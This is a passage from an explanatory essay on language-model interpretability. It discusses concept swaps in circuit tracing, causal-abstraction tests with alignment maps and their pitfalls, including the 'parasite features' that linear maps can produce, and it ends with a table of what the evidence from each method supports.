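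In similar work on concepts in 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in a commercial language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to re-express the model's activity as learned features, then followed how some features activated others. On the Dallas question, which Arora and colleagues also used, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", swapping in features for "hot" made the model answer with the word for "cold".

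Swapping a concept is a harder test than suppressing it, because almost any damage can stop a model from saying "Austin", but very few changes would make it say "Sacramento". In these cases the features coactivate with the concept and play its functional role, so by Freiesleben's definition the model represents Texas. Someone who holds the strong reading can still say that the model computes P(next token | context) and that Texas is a step in the calculation. But that step would then stand for Texas, which seems to be all a defender of concepts claims.

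### When the map does the work

To swap a concept, a researcher needs to know where it is in the activity, and she often finds out by training. Causal abstraction is a framework that turns this into a general test of whether a network carries out a given algorithm. Take sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm would note which of the two names comes up again and answer with the other one. The test goes as follows:

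1. An alignment map translates a layer's activity into new coordinates, a few of which are supposed to hold the algorithm's variable, here the order of the names.
2. The researcher runs two sentences with different orders, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, translates back, and lets the network finish.
3. She counts how often the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.
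4. She adjusts the map by gradient descent to make this count as high as possible.

The last step is risky because the researcher trains the map on the same answers used to judge it. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a researcher can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task if the map can be any reversible function. The main assumptions are that each layer gives different inputs different activations and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that can produce it.

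If every sentence produces its own pattern of activity, a complicated enough map can identify the sentence from that pattern, assign it the right value of the algorithm's variable, and, after the swap, produce whatever activity makes the later layers give the required answer. The network contributes little more than a unique code for each input.

Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. Using a flexible map, they matched the algorithm for the names perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task, and to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn it. In a model with 410 million parameters that learns the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training. A linear map came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training.

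When the researchers tested a flexible map on names that were not in its training data, the match failed. Memorising sentences doesn't help a map with new ones, so success on new cases is good evidence that the network, rather than the map, is performing the computation. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone could learn one that generalises.

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In language models, this may exclude few of the variables they represent. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reports no known case, as of 2025, of a large pretrained language model that represents a variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions, such as the months of the year, which form a loop. But linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*.

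Their example is a language model that makes verbs agree with the number of the subject. Suppose unit *g* is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, but the rest of the model doesn't use it. Unit *v* determines the verb, which is "is" when *v* is negative and "are" when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" gives *g* = −1, and "The woman next to the counter" gives *g* = 1. Both give *v* = −0.5, since both subjects need "is".

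A researcher now copies the woman's position along the diagonal, the direction in which *g* and *v* count equally, into the sentence about the man. This raises both units by 1, to *g* = 0 and *v* = 0.5, and the model writes "are". The verb changes because copying along the diagonal turns a difference in *g*, which has no effect on the output, into a change in *v*, which has nothing to do with gender. The swap therefore doesn't show that the model uses plural verbs for women, although it seems to.

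The researchers call this a parasite feature and found real examples. In Pythia 1B, they trained a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, that made the subject's gender control the number of the verb. That result is hard to believe, but a second one is more plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one benchmark includes the hypothesis that it keeps track of whether to carry a one. With a linear map, they found a place where swapping the carry had the right effect. For example, when the model received the "no carry" value from 18 + 11, it answered 27 + 64 with 81 instead of 91.

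Yet when they deleted the two dimensions the map had found, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as after deleting two random dimensions. They warn that other parts of the model may have compensated, but the model does not seem to need this "carry" to add.

They also describe how to recognise parasites by moving the activity to every point in the plane that the map finds and recording the model's output. If the map has found genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural sentences already lie in the regions where the model outputs "is" and "are". If it has found a parasite, the sentences differ along one diagonal and the output changes along the other. The direction from which the concept can be read therefore differs from the direction that changes the output, although the researcher's map assigns both to the same coordinate.

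Interventions can therefore answer the worry that information merely survives in the network without being used, but only if the map between activations and concepts is simple, the intervention is tested on new cases, and there is some evidence that the model uses the same place without intervention. The table shows what a positive result from each method would support under each of the three answers.

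| Positive result | Concepts in single units | Only conditional probabilities | Concepts stored holistically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A linear probe reads the concept and clearly beats its control task | Little support, unless one unit does nearly as well as the whole layer | The layer keeps information about the concept in an easily readable form | Some direction carries the information, but the network may not use it |
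| Predictions are sensitive to a concept activation vector | Support only if the vector lies along one unit | The predictions depend on something that goes with the concept in the example pictures | A direction carries the concept and affects the output, if the pictures rule out confounds such as colour |
| A sparse autoencoder finds a feature with a clear label that recurs across seeds and is absent from random networks | Support only if the feature lies along one unit | Training has produced a recurring pattern, possibly a step in computing the probabilities | A good candidate for the carrier, without proof of use |
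| Swapping the concept through a simple map gives the right new answers in new cases, and deleting the same place does damage | Strong support if the swap changes a single unit | The network computes its probabilities by way of a state that tracks the concept, which the strong reading has to explain | Strong support for a pattern, direction or curve as the carrier |
| The swap works only through an unrestricted map | None | None, since it also works in untrained networks | None |
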